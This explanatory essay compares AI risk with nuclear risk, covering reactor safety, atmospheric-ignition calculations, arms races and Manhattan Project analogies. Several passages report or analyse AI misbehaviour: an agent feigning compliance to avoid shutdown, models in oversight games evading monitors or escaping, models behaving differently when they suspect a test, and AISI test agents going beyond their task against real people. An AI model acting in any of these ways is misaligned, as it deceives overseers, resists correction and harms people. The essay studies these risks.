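# The comparison between AI risk and nuclear risk, and where it breaks down

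## What Robert Miles and others compare when they compare AI with nuclear technology

A nuclear analogy is an argument that draws a conclusion about artificial intelligence (AI) from the history, engineering or governance of nuclear technology. Engineers compare AI systems with reactors. Politicians call for a new Manhattan Project, after the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Policy scholars ask whether AI needs an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. These people are often talking about different dangers. A reactor meltdown and a nuclear war have little in common beyond some of the physics, so an argument that works for one can fail for the other.

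In a 2017 YouTube video, *Are AI Risks like Nuclear Risks?*, the British science communicator Robert Miles considered whether the dangers of advanced AI resemble those of nuclear technology, using nuclear safety engineering as the point of comparison. Miles had left a PhD in 2011 to explain AI safety to the public, and he has since discussed nuclear technology's record again in conversation.

In *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator* (2025), Liron Shapira suggested to Miles that the world's success with nuclear weapons looks more like a run of near misses. Miles agreed, citing two Soviet officers. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Vasily Arkhipov refused to consent to the launch of a nuclear torpedo from his submarine. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was false. Miles said that people who thought nuclear war was certain were wrong,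 but people who thought the risk unacceptably high were right, and the world escaped "only just". He compared this to the millennium bug, which caused few problems in 2000 because frightened programmers had fixed the critical software beforehand.

This is a good argument against inferring from a good outcome that the risk was low. It doesn't show how large the risk was, and an optimist could cite the same two officers as evidence that human checks work. That reading is less reassuring for AI, because it depends on a person being able to intervene, as Petrov was. In the scenario Miles described to Shapira, AI systems do more and more of the research that produces new AI systems, while the people who believe they are supervising can no longer follow what is happening.

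Miles also discussed engineering standards, though for skyscrapers, bridges and aircraft rather than reactors. He said engineers on such a project would already be having the wrong debate if they were arguing about which single-digit percentage was the chance of killing everyone involved. He wants a technical argument, with checked assumptions, that the catastrophe will not happen, so that the only remaining risk is that the argument is wrong. Miles thinks nobody has such an argument for advanced AI, and he regards any estimate of the chance of catastrophe between 10% and 90% as defensible.

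### The basic terms

Nuclear technology relies on fission, in which the nucleus of a heavy atom such as uranium-235 absorbs a neutron and splits, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. When those neutrons split other nuclei, the result is a self-sustaining chain reaction. A reactor keeps the reaction at a steady rate, while a bomb lets it grow until the device blows itself apart.

An AI model is a file of numbers, called model weights. Training adjusts these numbers, often billions of them, until the model's outputs score well on a measure the developers have chosen. Anyone who obtains the file can copy it, whereas nobody can copy a kilogram of uranium. But training requires a scarce resource called compute, which means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models and the processing they do. The historian Chris Miller explained in EconoFact's *On the Economics Geopolitics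 and Technological Challenges of AI* (2025) that the chipmaker Nvidia started out in gaming and realised in the 2000s that the mathematics of drawing images on a screen was close to the mathematics of AI.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. Miles gave an example of failure in *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast. Suppose a company tells a very capable system to make its bank balance as large as possible. The company also cares about the law, its staff and many other things, but the instruction includes none of them. Almost any of them could be traded for a little more money, and a system that maximised the balance would make every such trade. The result is a nuisance if the system is weak, but the worry is about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every intellectual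 task.

### Four nuclear hazards and their AI counterparts

"Nuclear risk" covers at least four hazards, each with its own cause and its own remedy.

The oldest is radiation injury. In the 1910s and 1920s, American factories paid young women to paint watch dials with radium, and the women shaped their brushes with their lips. Many fell ill with bone disease or cancer, and some died. The harm came from routine exposure to a material whose effects their employers had not taken seriously. The remedies are shielding, dose limits and badges that record exposure. The AI counterpart is the harm that comes from ordinary use of today's systems, such as faulty decisions or a flood of fake images. Miles told Shapira that current AI causes the sort of problems new technologies usually cause, and that societies usually cope with them. The patterns of harm are fairly similar, but the remedies are harder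 to compare because there is no unit for measuring exposure to synthetic media as there is for radiation.

Reactor accidents are the second hazard. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 while its operators were running a safety test. The AI counterpart is a misaligned system that does serious damage while pursuing a goal its developers did not mean to give it. Both are accident risks, meaning that nobody intended the harm. But there is an important difference between them. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, pointed out in a March 2022 talk that a nuclear meltdown stays passive and a misaligned AI agent does not. Molten fuel can spread a long way, but a misaligned agent could also plan ways around the people trying to contain it.

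In the Clearer Thinking episode, Miles explained why a capable AI agent might mislead its operators. Being switched off interferes with nearly any goal, so a system that chooses actions by how well they serve a goal will tend to favour those that keep it running. If it understands its operators well enough, one such action is to behave as they wish until they can no longer stop it. A reactor does not pass inspections in order to avoid being shut down. Drawing on computer security, Miles said that most systems can tolerate a few flaws because anything is very unlikely to trigger them, but an AI system may itself be searching for the flaws.

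Reactor accidents also left survivors, who changed designs and rules afterwards. Miles doubts that AI accidents will offer the same chance to learn. He told Shapira that an AI failure frightening enough to persuade people might require about as much capability as one from which nobody recovers, so there may be no useful warning beforehand. But he also said that the number and variety of flawed models now in use give the world more chances of an early scare than he would have predicted in 2010.

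The third hazard is the deliberate use of nuclear weapons, which countries try to prevent through deterrence, arms control and keeping nuclear material away from people who would misuse it. The AI counterpart is misuse risk, where a person or government uses a model to attack computer networks or help make a biological weapon, for example. Both involve intentional harm, but most of the circumstances differ. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) noted that states developed nuclear technology and kept tight control of it, whereas private companies and commercial uses drive AI research. They added that the catastrophic risks of using nuclear weapons are certain and comparatively well understood. Nobody can map the damage from a misused AI model the way they can for a nuclear blast.

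A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that the differences between the two technologies outweigh the similarities. Tens of firms and countries develop AI, which makes its spread much harder to limit, so the article recommended working mainly on norms of responsible behaviour instead of trying to restrict access to the technology. This argument is about control and does not settle whether the two technologies could cause comparable harm.

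Petrov's case shows that accident and misuse can overlap. The Soviet Union had deliberately built and aimed its missiles, but launching them in response to a false alarm would have been a mistake by its own standards. A failure of military AI could also involve both.

The last hazard, which never happened, was that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Some physicists feared this before the first test and did calculations to rule it out. The AI counterpart is a first superintelligence that is misaligned and that nobody can correct. In both cases, the danger comes from entering conditions no one has experienced, and small trials cannot fully establish beforehand whether those conditions are safe. The stakes probably match more closely here than in the other three comparisons, but the methods match poorly because the physicists knew which reactions to worry about and could quantify them.

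### Chernobyl or the arms race

Three of these four hazards involve harm that nobody wants, and in 2019 a contributor to an online forum on AI safety used that fact to question a common comparison. People worried about AI often compare coordinating around it with coordinating around nuclear weapons. The contributor argued that, if we set military uses aside and look only at misalignment, Chernobyl would be a better comparison, because states build nuclear weapons to threaten harm, while a misaligned AI would be an accident, which everyone can agree they don't want. The AI case also has no counterpart to mutually assured destruction, in which each side holds back because the other would retaliate.

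The obvious reply is that competitors trade safety for capability. All parties may dislike accidents and still disagree about how much to give up to prevent them, and the nuclear power industry has had serious accidents even though everyone dislikes them. Other contributors supported this argument with a simple model of a race between two sides. Each side would most like to succeed itself, but would rather its rival succeed than have anybody build a misaligned system. If taking a little more risk makes a side a little faster, each has a reason to add risk whenever the other draws level, and both may end up abandoning caution.

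The contributor who had started the discussion answered with a numerical example in which one team has let its risk of disaster rise to 99% and its rival is at 98%. If the first team withdraws, the rival might slow down, since nobody is chasing it, and bring its own risk to 1%. The first team's expected value would then be 0.99B + 0.01A, where A is the value of a disaster and B is the value of the rival's success. If the first team instead presses on and finishes first, its expected value is 0.01C + 0.99A, where C is the value of its own success. With A set at 0 and C at 1, racing makes sense only if B is below about 0.01, meaning that the team values its rival's success at less than about a hundredth of its own.

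The calculation depends heavily on the rival actually slowing down. If the rival stays at 98%, withdrawal is worth only 0.02B, and B must be more than half of C to justify it. Each side would also prefer the other to withdraw, which turns the race into a game of chicken. Finally, the calculation assumes that both teams know and accept the same risk figures, which seems to me the weakest assumption for AI. A company that puts its own risk at 1% and its rival's at 20% will see pressing on as the cautious choice, even if it sincerely wants no accident.

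The 2019 argument also depended on conditions at the time. Its author noted that AI researchers published openly, that governments took little interest in general AI, and that OpenAI and DeepMind were not adversaries as the United States and Germany had been. The author granted that openness was already declining, and in 2023 OpenAI withheld the design details of its GPT-4 model, citing competition among its reasons. In the 2025 interview, Miles claimed that the people running the leading companies believe there is a double-digit percentage chance that success would drive humanity extinct, and that they are carrying on regardless. If he is even roughly right, a shared dislike of accidents is not enough to prevent a race. Chernobyl is still the better comparison for the harm itself, though it is less useful for explaining why anyone would risk it.

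### The 2023 statement and the Stanford objection

The best-known pairing of AI with nuclear danger is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it. Frost and Miotti, in *What if AI just keeps getting smarter*, count Nobel Prize winners, top AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies among them. Miles praised the wording to Shapira, who liked that it makes the point without requiring anyone to settle on a probability.

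Some who cite the statement hold a much stronger view. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, quotes it and calls human extinction the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. The statement commits its signatories only to ranking AI with nuclear war as a priority. It does not address whether the two would unfold in similar ways or call for similar remedies.

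*Today's AI Threat*, a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, objects to equating AI with the sudden, extreme effects of a nuclear attack. Instead, it compares AI to nuclear winter, the global cooling and crop failure that could follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked the sunlight. On this view, AI disrupts global systems through long and uncertain chains of effects. The article says some of these have already started, with disinformation spreading distrust, social media algorithms deepening polarisation, and mass-produced fake media eroding democratic life. It also warns that all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous dynamics of the nuclear arms race, and that a careless analogy could bring that thinking back.

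This criticism is a little unfair to the 2023 sentence, which makes no claim about speed. It applies better to what many readers picture when they see the words "nuclear war". But nuclear winter is a poor example for arguing that the stakes are lower, because a severe one could starve far more people than the bombs killed. How fast a harm arrives and how bad it gets are separate questions. Miles left the question of speed open in 2025, when he said that advanced AI might wipe people out at once or might gradually outcompete them until they hardly mattered. The gradual version would look a lot like the slow cascade that the Stanford objection describes, and it could still end in the outcome the signatories fear.

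## Reactor safety and calculated risk: what carries over to AI

Before a reactor starts up, nuclear engineers have to produce a technical argument much like the one Miles wants for AI. They can do this because a chain reaction's behaviour depends on a few measurable quantities.

### How a reactor stays stable

The central quantity is the multiplication factor, k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, holds steady if k is exactly 1, and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Operators lower k by pushing in control rods, which contain a neutron absorber such as cadmium or boron, and raise it by pulling them out.

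The speed of growth also depends on T, the average time between one generation of neutrons and the next. Over a time t, the power multiplies by k^(t/T). Suppose k is 1.001, so each generation is a tenth of a percent larger than the last. If T is 0.1 seconds, ten generations pass in a second and power grows by about 1%, which leaves an operator plenty of time to push a rod in. If T is 0.0001 seconds, ten thousand generations pass in that second and power grows about 22,000-fold, too fast for anyone to react.

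Reactors run in the slow regime because of delayed neutrons. Fission releases most of its neutrons almost instantly, but about 0.65% of those from uranium-235 emerge later, as fragments of the split nuclei decay over seconds or minutes. These delayed neutrons raise the average generation time in a typical reactor from roughly 0.0001 seconds to about 0.1 seconds. This only helps while the chain reaction depends on them. Once k passes about 1.0065, a point called prompt criticality, the instant ("prompt") neutrons can sustain the growth by themselves and the short generation time takes over.

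Most reactors also have negative feedback, meaning that heat lowers k. Hot fuel captures more neutrons without splitting. In a water-cooled reactor, the water also expands as it heats and gets worse at slowing neutrons to the speeds at which they most readily split uranium-235. Small surges in power therefore die down on their own. At low power, Chernobyl's reactor had positive feedback, because more power made more steam bubbles in the cooling water, and the bubbles raised k.

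Finally, reactors have several barriers between radioactive material and the public: a ceramic fuel pellet, a sealed metal tube, a steel vessel and usually a concrete containment building. AI developers also layer defences, such as safety training, monitoring and limits on what a model can access. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends combining several control methods and trying to quantify their joint chance of success. Three layers that each fail one time in a hundred will all fail together one time in a million only if their failures are independent. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami knocked out most of the backup generators. An AI agent searching for flaws, as Miles described, could also defeat several layers at once.

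### What Chicago Pile-1 relied on

On 2 December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started the first reactor in a rackets court under the stands of a University of Chicago sports field. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI tell the story in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online supplement to their book about superintelligence. The pile consisted of uranium and 45,000 graphite blocks inside a rubber enclosure. It had no steel vessel or containment building. One control rod was a wooden plank with a cadmium sheet nailed to it.

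Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced beforehand that the radiation would now climb without levelling off. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold before he shut the pile down. He had raised k to 1.0006, at which power doubles in about 1,155 generations, so a two-minute doubling time means that each generation took about a tenth of a second on average. If every neutron had been prompt, the power would have doubled roughly every tenth of a second. Fermi knew about delayed neutrons and used less than a tenth of the 0.65% margin that they provided.

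Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the Chicago pile was safe because Fermi understood it, since it had almost none of the visible precautions that people now expect. Inspectors and handbooks would not have helped much if nobody had known what was happening inside it. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are very far from understanding their systems that well. They also disagree with people who find it reassuring that experts can't agree on where the danger begins, and see that disagreement as a reason to stop making AI more powerful.

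They do not claim that Fermi acted fully responsibly. An unknown effect might have pushed k to 1.02 before anyone could dump in the emergency cadmium, and they accept that the risk was defensible partly because the worst outcome was the ruin of Chicago rather than human extinction.

This argument's point about margins is hard to dispute, since a team that cannot calculate k cannot know to stop at 1.0006. It is much less certain that AI has a threshold resembling prompt criticality. The closest candidate is AI that does AI research, where each improvement helps to produce the next. Nobody has established whether that loop has a k above 1, or how long one of its generations lasts. If every round has to wait for new chips or slow experiments, those delays would slow the loop as delayed neutrons slow the chain reaction in a reactor, though they might shrink as the systems improve.

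### Numerical limits and the burden of proof

Engineers turn this kind of knowledge into a number through probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs, and trace what happens if each safety system works or fails. In an invented example, a plant loses outside power once in 100 years, its backup generators all fail to start once in every 1,000 attempts, and the staff fail to restore cooling soon enough in one case in 10. Multiplying these gives an estimated frequency of core damage by that route of once in a million years. The engineers then add up all the routes they have found and compare the total with the regulator's limit.

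*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) reports that reactor designs in the United States must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. The American regulator also wants the risk of death from reactor accidents to stay below 0.1% of certain other risks the public faces.

Reactor risk assessments can be too optimistic. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores have melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, although this average combines old and new designs and countries with different rules. An assessment can include only the causes of an accident that somebody has thought of. Even so, an outsider can check an assessment line by line and find mistakes.

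Wasil and colleagues want AI developers to carry a similar burden of proof. Under their proposal, a regulator would choose categories of risk and set a threshold for each, and a developer would have to show in advance that its risks stay below them. Their illustrative thresholds are 1 in 100,000 for AI escaping human control, 1 in 100,000 for a major biological attack that AI made possible, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. They don't attach a time period to these figures, and a real rule would need one, because 1 in 100,000 per year is a very different limit from 1 in 100,000 per model.

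Wasil and colleagues describe three kinds of technical evidence. Behavioural evidence comes from a model's outputs under testing. Cognitive evidence comes from inside the model. For instance, a developer might have to pick out the deceptive models from a batch of 100 whose outputs look identical. Developmental evidence concerns how the developer built the system, and ideally includes mathematical proofs that it will stay within set bounds. They acknowledged that the last two kinds were immature. In 2024 they knew of no research on model internals that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case, and of few formal guarantees for leading systems.

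*Taking control* (2023) goes further and proposes prohibiting development above a certain level of computing power without affirmative evidence of safety. It cites nuclear risk assessment as a model but states that AI experts do not know how to produce such evidence. Applied strictly, the rule would therefore ban this development until someone finds out how. Its supporters may want that, but it goes beyond asking AI companies to do what reactor operators already do.

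In *When code isn't law*, Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) also start from the premise that regulators cannot directly analyse or audit a deep-learning system against rules, because its behaviour comes from training rather than line-by-line design. They would still adapt the expert-agency model that has worked for aviation and nuclear power. They want the agency to have powers to license, to require disclosure of training data and to intervene quickly, while governments support research into AI designs that can be proved safe.

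### Whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere

Scientists feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere before any reactor regulation existed. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts how a group under Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller was studying the hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1942 when Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion would create heat without precedent on Earth. This heat seemed capable of making nuclei in the air or the sea fuse, releasing more heat until the reaction spread around the world. Oppenheimer took the idea to his superior, the physicist Arthur Compton. Further calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that this could not happen, and that it had looked possible only because Teller's assumptions were so cautious.

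Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, set out the argument in a 1946 report, a year after the first bomb test. They deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that any two nitrogen nuclei that collided hard enough would fuse, and that each fusion would release as much energy as it plausibly could. Even so, they found that at every temperature hot electrons would radiate away more energy than fusion released, by a factor of at least 1.6. No bomb could heat nearly enough air to the temperature where the margin was smallest. They still thought the argument was complex and had too little experimental support, and they called further work "highly desirable".

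The famous number from this episode is less well documented. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* traces it to a 1959 article in which the novelist Pearl S. Buck recalled a conversation with Compton. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations came out slightly below that. Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical division, rejected this in 1976 and said that ignition was "simply impossible". Compton lived for three years after the article and never disputed it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls the story apocryphal and gives the figure as three in 100,000, ten times higher. The 1946 report compares energies and contains no such probability. If Compton did name a figure, it was probably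 the risk he was prepared to accept.

Ord is not sure that the scientists handled the danger well, and he cites the Castle Bravo test of 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 5 megatons by Ord's figures, or about 6 by others. They assumed that only the lithium-6 in the fuel would react, but the lithium-7 contributed even more energy, and the bomb yielded about 15 megatons. The designers had spent longer on this calculation than Teller's group had on theirs, and they knew more about fusion by then. Ord thinks the chance of a major error should be under 1% when the whole world is at stake. He suggests that a separate team could have repeated the ignition analysis while a "red team" argued for stopping.

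His point implies a lower limit on how small a risk a calculation can establish. Suppose a calculation shows that a disaster is impossible, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is wrong and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The overall risk is then 1 in 100,000, about three times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton.

### The Compton constant and a 10% estimate

Engels and colleagues, including the physicist Max Tegmark, call the probability of losing control of a superintelligence the "Compton constant". They want researchers to calculate it, and their paper tries out a method.

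Researchers had AI models play four games in which one side, called Houdini, tries to get past oversight and the other, the Guard, tries to prevent it. In one game, Houdini hides a flaw in a computer program and the Guard inspects the code. In another, Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from the company that made it. The researchers used the results to give each model chess-style ratings. If the Guard's rating is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). They then calculated how well a chain of overseers would do, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Oversight has to succeed at every step, so the probability that the whole chain works is the product of the probabilities for each step, much as the probability of a reactor accident sequence is the product of the probabilities of the events in it.

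When the strongest model was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debating game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the escape game. The debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. Engels and colleagues do not present any of these numbers as the Compton constant. The games are simple, and the models misbehaved because they were instructed to. They propose that the same method, applied in realistic settings, would eventually produce an estimate of the constant.

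They also show why a single figure is not enough. If the world takes the same risk p at regular intervals, its chance of still being in control halves after ln(1/2)/ln(1 − p) intervals. If it takes the risk once a year, that is about six and a half years when p is 10% and about 230,000 years when p is three in a million.

Nobody has a calculated value to put into that formula, so people use their own judgment. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic over the risk of human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed with him. According to Ali (2026), Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan to solve the problem. He considered current models low-risk, so his figure mostly concerns systems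 that do not exist yet.

Ten percent is more than 30,000 times Compton's reported limit, or more than 3,000 times the version that Engels and colleagues give. But the two numbers are different in kind. A critic can test the assumptions behind a calculated bound one at a time. In 1999, for example, physicists considered whether a new particle collider might produce matter that would destroy the Earth. According to AI Impacts, one group used the observed frequency of supernovae to put the risk below two in 100 million. The physicist Adrian Kent replied that this still allowed for 120 expected deaths, and proposed a limit of one in a quadrillion per year. Kent could dispute whether the risk was acceptable because anyone could examine the calculation.

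Hubinger's 10% is one well-placed person's judgment after years of work on the problem. Another expert with much the same evidence could say 1% or 90%, and the two would have no calculation they could check to find out who had made a mistake. Hubinger's estimate also covers ten years of decisions by many companies, while Compton's concerned a bomb.

The comparison still has some value. Even if Hubinger's estimate is a thousand times too high, the risk is more than 30 times what Compton would reportedly have accepted, and Compton believed he was racing the Nazis. Anyone who claims that AI meets the 1942 standard needs an argument that the risk is tiny, and it isn't enough to point out that 10% is only an opinion.

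### Testing a system that may notice the test

A regulator without a theory might hope to rely on testing instead. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing a rate under 1 in 100,000 would take around 300,000 trials without a failure, a large number but one that is feasible for software.

The trials have to resemble real use, which is difficult to achieve with AI. Carlsmith's observation that a meltdown is passive matters most here. A valve does not behave better because an engineer is watching it, so its test results are evidence of how it will perform in the plant. An AI system may be able to tell a test from real use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before their release. In the research behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's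 Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 looked inside the model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and letting that shape a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of the audit transcripts met that standard, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The model might behave the same way when it thinks nobody is checking, but 300,000 clean trials cannot establish that if it suspects a test in nearly all of them.

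Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar. Their software detected emissions tests and made the engines run cleaner during them, so years of official results were misleading. Engineers had written that software deliberately, and investigators could eventually find it. Training may produce the same behaviour in an AI model without anyone intending it, and there is no equivalent piece of code to look for.

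### Safety practices that need no theory

Much of reactor safety depends on practices that have little to do with equations, and many people who draw on nuclear regulation have these practices in mind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that take lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Those on domestic safety recommend measures that don't require knowing the AI equivalent of k: a strong safety culture inside companies, reporting of accidents and near misses, and an outside body with the power to audit. One of them also suggests that developers decide in advance which events they will have to report.

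AISI has already worked this way. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone well beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened the agents' internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI could resume most of the work by 1 October. All of these steps are familiar in nuclear engineering, and it would be foolish to put off such measures until somebody has a theory of AI.

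Yudkowsky and Soares would compare these to the inspectors standing around Fermi's pile. They have a point about the accident they fear most, because people can learn from an incident only if someone notices the failure and can stop the system afterwards. AISI could do both, but its own tests also suggest that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Even if governments required incident reports and independent audits from every leading developer tomorrow, a regulator would still have no sound basis for certifying that the risk of losing control was below 1 in 100,000.

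## The Manhattan Project and the arms race as models for AI

Some American officials fear losing a race for advanced AI more than they fear an accident. Their model is the Manhattan Project, in which the state chose one goal, put enormous resources into a secret programme, and finished before its enemies did.

In Ord's account, the American bomb effort spent three years under a badly run committee, whose head filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his scientists. The government spent about $15 million in the three years before it made a major commitment and $1.8 billion in the three years after. At its peak, the project employed about one American in a thousand. Nobody knew which method of separating uranium-235 would work, so the managers funded several at once and developed a plutonium bomb alongside. The project finished its first uranium and plutonium bombs within three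 days of each other. All five major powers in the war tried to build a bomb, but only the United States succeeded before the war ended.

### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

The best-known proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its 2024 annual report called for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recounts. AGI roughly means AI that can match people across all kinds of mental work.

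Members of the Trump administration have since taken up the comparison. In February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026). His department posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project" (quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*). In November 2025 the White House launched the Genesis Mission with an order calling for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (text reposted by a commenter on the blog Moon of Alabama, 2025).

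The Genesis Mission itself is more modest. It links the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research, and works with private companies, whereas the commission had asked for a race to AGI.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes a version of the project aimed at safety, in which the government would build models far more powerful than companies can currently afford, including some that may be dangerous. Researchers would study how these models fail, using data centres with no connection to outside networks. This would give the state its own expertise, but it would also create systems that people such as Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build.

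### The finish line, the builders and the money

The Manhattan Project had a clear end point, because the bomb would either explode or not. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that nuclear weapons are unusual because even an old, crude one transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI increases continuously. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* also rejects the idea of a single finish line and a single winner.

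That objection is strong if AI spreads like earlier technologies with uses across the economy, which took years or decades to change how countries worked. It is weaker if AI systems start improving their successors so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes permanent. The case for a crash programme depends heavily on this second possibility. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, treats both possibilities as serious.

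Former deputy energy secretary Daniel Poneman concluded in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024) that any simple application of the Manhattan model to AI soon fails because private companies lead AI development. The American AI effort is well funded. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year. In 2025, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together made capital investments of more than 1% of GDP, much of it for AI.

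Civilian use makes a government takeover harder still. The US government was the only customer for the bomb and could keep the whole project closed to outsiders. AI companies raise money by promising to sell their models widely, so a government that kept the best models to itself would also cut off revenue that helps to pay for the next ones. It could compensate the companies or fund the work itself, but either would be a much larger intervention than adding public money to private companies' AI development.

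### What secrecy achieved

The wartime record gives little reason to count on the supposed benefit of a secret national project, a lead that its managers could use to make the technology safe.

According to Ord, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933 and kept quiet because he saw its military uses. When news of fission became public in January 1939, he set out to persuade other physicists to keep quiet too, but a bad cold delayed him. Three of them independently thought of a chain reaction within about a week. One, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, decided to publish, and in April his team reported that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. German officials held a secret meeting on fission a week later.

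Secrecy sometimes worked. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor, while a German team wrongly concluded that it would not and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. But Soviet spies got into Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, despite its far stricter secrecy. Ord calls their success "dramatic". The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device, tested in 1949, closely copied it.

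Spies gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb, but it still had to build reactors and produce the plutonium. Stolen model weights are a working system, and the thief needs only enough chips to run it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may need government help to stop determined states from stealing weights. This is a good argument for state involvement in security, but it doesn't support postponing safety research until one country is ahead, because a rival with the stolen weights could erase the lead before anyone had used it.

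### The June 2026 shutdown

The American government took control of leading AI models in the summer of 2026, but in a very different way from the Manhattan Project. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary framework for the most capable models and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

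The controls restricted access by foreign nationals. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not verify users' nationality in real time. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back early under a separate approval. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

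On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and it got permission for a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events and argues that the threat of export controls made the framework "voluntary" in name only. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects to the president exercising such power without public rules or court review. The framework was still secret in October, when Adam Conner, who wrote the think tank's piece, published *The Many Open Questions* (2026) in the journal Lawfare. He listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers.

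So Washington can quickly stop a company from offering a model. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, by contrast decided what his laboratories built and when. In June 2026 the government stepped in after a company had designed, trained and released its models, and it knew about their abilities partly because the company had announced them. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the approach that month as case-by-case interventions without clear rules. A state-led race to AGI would need much more, including control over what companies train.

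### Does the comparison mislead?

Rebecca Gibbons, writing in September 2026, thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She says three parts of the comparison are neglected: who commands the technology, how safe it is, and how calling AI development a Manhattan Project affects policy. On command, she compares the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of the heads of the leading AI companies, who also make momentous decisions alone when they release models. But a missile does its damage directly, whereas a released model does harm later, through the many people who may misuse it. Nuclear history has no real equivalent of giving the public such a powerful tool.

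Gibbons still finds the analogy useful as a warning about concentrated power. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, and most Americans are uncomfortable with one person having that authority. Gibbons also wants the government to have time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A government that believes it is in a sprint will struggle to take that time, which seems the most practical reason to be wary of the Manhattan Project label.

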